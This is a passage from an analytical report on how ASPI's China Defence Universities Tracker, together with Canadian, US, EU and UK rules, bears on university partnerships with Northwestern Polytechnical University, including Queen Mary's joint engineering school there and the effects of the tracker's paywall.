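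Stoff and colleagues argue that basic internet searches and sources such as the tracker would have identified many, though not all, of the laboratories. They conclude that US institutions either failed to make simple checks or ignored the risks. The study is better evidence that the tracker could have helped than that universities neglected it, because a published paper doesn't show whether anyone checked the partner, and some of the earliest papers must describe work that began before the tracker existed.

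In Britain, critics have used the ratings to pressure universities. In February 2021, the think tank Civitas published a study of 20 British universities' ties with 29 military-linked Chinese universities. *MI6 fears over UK university links to Beijing*, a Mail on Sunday article by Birrell and Owen, reported that ASPI rated 12 of the Chinese universities very high risk and ten high risk. Two years later, The Times used the ratings in an investigation and reported that 21 leading British universities had "very high risk" partners.

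The ratings can become distorted as other people repeat them. Radio Free Asia's *Concerns grow over British universities' ties with military-linked Chinese partners* (2023) reports that The Times described many other partnerships as posing "no risk" on ASPI's scale, which has no such grade. The same article wrongly places the Seven Sons under China's defence ministry.

### Government lists and funding rules

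Canada names NPU in its restrictions on federal research grants. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Named Research Organizations* (2024) lists the university under several versions of its name, along with the other six of the Seven Sons. It says the listed organisations pose the highest risk to Canada's national security because of their direct or indirect connections with military, defence and state security bodies. This is close to ASPI's idea of proximity, but the document doesn't mention the tracker, so the similarity doesn't show that Canada used it.

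The list applies only in combination with a second list, of sensitive technologies. According to the Government of Canada's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, researchers first decide whether their project would advance a listed technology. Improving an AI system would count, but using one to sort data for a social science project wouldn't. If the project would advance a listed technology, generally everyone with a named role in the application must sign a form stating that they aren't currently affiliated with a listed organisation and receive no money or other support from one. A researcher with a post at NPU would have to give it up before joining the project. Students and staff without a named role don't sign the form, but they must follow the same rule while they work on the grant.

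Writing a paper with someone at NPU doesn't make a Canadian researcher affiliated with NPU. However, if the paper comes from a grant covered by the policy, including an NPU co-author could break the rules. There are exceptions, such as when a team member moved to NPU only after leaving the project.

Canada's policy limits a commonly feared effect of rating or listing institutions, which is that suspicion will fall on everyone who has studied or worked at them. It ignores past affiliations, and officials choose applications for routine checks at random, using only the application number. The Government of Canada also says that the list isn't meant for decisions on student admissions, and that excluding people because of their ethnicity or country of origin is discriminatory and doesn't make research more secure.

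Joske's visa proposal offers less protection, because a researcher could face extra scrutiny for having worked at NPU in any field. He expected better risk management to leave the vast majority of Chinese students in Australia unaffected. But a search by institution can cover many more people than those with a known military role. According to Radio Free Asia, the defence analyst Robert Clark counted at least 60 Chinese nationals from high-risk, military-linked institutions working at British universities in a 2022 paper. Clark found two who were simultaneously listed as serving members of the PLA.

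The US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, keeps a list of foreign institutions that it believes engage in "problematic activities". A 2018 law requires the list, usually called the 1286 list after the relevant section of the law. The department's *Introduction to Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286* describes it as a way to counter unwanted foreign influence. The latest edition, from July 2026, has 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran. The Standard's *US blacklists Fudan Shanghai Jiao Tong universities over national security fears* names NPU among them. A place on the list doesn't show that US officials relied on ASPI, because they have their own intelligence.

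The list affects NPU's American partners. Kharon, a company that sells information on sanctions and other risks, reports that the department has been unable to fund fundamental research involving a listed institution since the start of the 2026 fiscal year. The Jerusalem Post reports that the department has also ordered 30 American universities to audit their ties with listed institutions. The University of Illinois advises its researchers to use extreme caution even with informal collaborations. This advice goes much further than the funding rule requires and could discourage legal work.

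The European Union excludes NPU from its research programme, Horizon Europe, because NPU belongs to China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). Corvinus University in Budapest says in a summary of the 2026–27 rules that they fully exclude universities affiliated with MIIT. The European Commission adopted the *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027* in December 2025. Science|Business reported on an earlier draft that would have removed the Seven Sons completely.

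An applicant therefore can't include NPU in a Horizon Europe project, even one with no military use. UKRO's *Summary of EC Webinar on Novelties in the Implementation Strategy* says other Chinese organisations can still join research projects in some areas. Anyone can find out that NPU belongs to MIIT without using the tracker.

Britain also screens individual applicants. Under its Academic Technology Approval Scheme, students and researchers from certain countries need a certificate before they can get a visa for postgraduate work in sensitive subjects. The scheme is mainly meant to keep technology out of foreign programmes for weapons of mass destruction. Queen Mary University of London's *Queen Mary Research Security and Export Controls Policy* (2025) notes that the scheme covers only activities in Britain. British universities that teach or do research in China also have to consider export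 controls.

### Queen Mary's engineering school at NPU

Queen Mary University of London is one of those universities. It launched a joint institute with NPU in 2016 to teach materials engineering in English on NPU's campuses in Xi'an. China's Ministry of Education approved the institute, and Queen Mary reported a first intake of 249 undergraduates. The institute offers degrees in materials science and in polymer materials, and graduates receive a degree from each university. By late 2024 the joint programmes had more than 900 students, according to Queen Mary's page *Northwestern Polytechnic University*, which also states that NPU is affiliated to MIIT.

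The partnership covered both teaching and research from the start. Queen Mary University of London announced plans for a joint research centre at the launch. When the first students arrived, the two universities signed an agreement for a joint research institute in advanced materials and structures. Academics from both universities would lead its five centres.

The research plans are harder to assess than the degrees. NPU has defence laboratories for heat-resistant composites and for aircraft structures, so some work on "advanced materials and structures" could easily fall within its defence research areas. This overlap doesn't show that any joint project had a military purpose, but anyone applying Joske's rule would have to examine the institute's projects one by one.

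The Civitas study drew wider attention to the partnership in 2021. Birrell and Owen noted that Queen Mary had praised NPU's strengths in aerospace and marine engineering, while NPU described itself as devoted to serving China's defence industry. A Queen Mary spokesperson said the university was "proud" of the partnership and had followed "rigorous procedures" on security and ethics. In 2023, The Times named Queen Mary among universities with partners that ASPI rated very high risk.

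The spokesperson didn't say what those procedures had revealed about NPU. The 2025 policy gives more detail on how Queen Mary checks partners in general. Staff must look up a Chinese partner on two British sanctions lists and on the US Consolidated Screening List, which includes the Entity List, so a search for NPU should produce a match. Queen Mary also asks them to consider whether the partner has links to the military or the arms industry. The tracker would help here, but Queen Mary doesn't name it in the policy.

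If a proposal is in a sensitive field, such as materials technology, and might involve an export, the lead researcher has to describe the item, its recipient and its intended use. The university's compliance board can decide difficult cases. Agreements for research that might fall under export controls must let a party leave immediately if the other breaks those controls. This requirement resembles the termination clauses Joske recommended, though he also wanted them to cover ethics and academic freedom.

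Under the policy, teaching overseas or online can also count as an export, because staff might transfer controlled technology that way. Material already public is exempt, so a standard undergraduate course should cause little difficulty. Teaching unpublished results on a heat-resistant composite could require a licence, unless the results qualified as basic scientific research.

Despite the criticism, the Queen Mary University of London Engineering School, NPU, welcomed a new class in September 2025. A panel from the Institute of Materials, Minerals and Mining, a British professional body, visited for two days in April 2026. By contrast, the University of Manchester cancelled an agreement with China Electronics Technology Group Corporation in early 2021, after a parliamentary committee wrote to the university about the company's links to mass surveillance of Uyghurs.

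### A language exchange and a drone project

Suppose a university receives two proposals for work with NPU. One would send ten students to Xi'an for a summer of Chinese classes. The other would develop software that keeps drones in formation after they lose their satellite signal.

ASPI's rating can prompt a university to look more closely at both, but it can't distinguish between them. The university would check whether the language course includes laboratory visits or research placements, and what personal data NPU would collect. If the course consists only of classes, NPU gains little of military value and the university has no strong reason to refuse.

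The drone project is different because NPU has a defence laboratory for drones, and armed forces need aircraft that can cope with jammed satellite signals. Joske's rule would exclude the project even if the NPU researchers involved had no military contracts.

| Rule | Language exchange | Drone-control project |
|---|---|---|
| ASPI rating of the partner | Very high risk | Very high risk |
| The 2019 report's rule on defence research areas | Allowed, with checks | Avoid |
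| Canadian federal research grants | Not covered | No grant if NPU researchers take part and the work advances a listed technology |
| US Department of War funding for fundamental research | Not covered | No funding |
| Horizon Europe 2026–27 | NPU ineligible | NPU ineligible |

Many proposals would fall between the two. Using the drones to count seabirds, for example, would be a civilian purpose, but the flight software might be just as useful to an army. The university could let NPU's biologists analyse the photographs and keep the flight software out of the project.

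Some academics would object that the drone researchers intend to publish their results, so NPU could read them anyway. In 2021, British universities similarly told Birrell and Owen that much of their research appears in open scientific literature. Joske answers that a foreign partner also gains training and expertise. This is a good argument against a long engineering project, in which visitors learn how to build and test a system, but a much weaker one against a paper that only analyses public data.

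Stoff and colleagues take the stricter view that any collaboration with a designated Chinese defence laboratory is a critical risk, even if the research is fundamental or has a civilian purpose. They want Congress to cut off science funding for Americans who work with specified high-risk institutions. Clear prohibitions are easier to enforce than case-by-case judgements and save universities from investigating every project, but they also stop some harmless research. A ban on named laboratories would stop less of it than a ban on all of NPU, provided universities could tell which laboratory a partner really worked in.

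### The paywall

ASPI says the paywall it introduced in September 2025 keeps the project sustainable and protects its work at a time when others often republish independent research. Subscriptions also help pay for frequent updates. Three sample profiles remain free, but NPU's isn't one of them.

The cost is hardest to justify for a small institution that wants to check one partner. ASPI sells access for 12 months at a time, with no refunds for early cancellation, and paying monthly costs more overall. Organisations can buy a licence together, which may help. RUSI's *Who Pays the Price for Managing China-Related Risks in UK Universities?* argues more generally that the British government should reduce universities' costs in managing these risks and compensate them.

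A university without a subscription can still use the 2019 report, CIRCL's copy of the old entry and the government lists. These sources are enough to establish that NPU has close military ties, though they may not reflect recent changes.

The paywall also makes ASPI's work harder to check. Subscribers aren't allowed to share the material with outsiders or use software to collect it in bulk, so a researcher would probably need ASPI's permission to compare all the profiles and test how consistently it applies its ratings. If a university turns down a scientist's project, the scientist might not be able to see the evidence behind NPU's rating. ASPI warns subscribers not to rely solely on the tracker for legal or compliance decisions.
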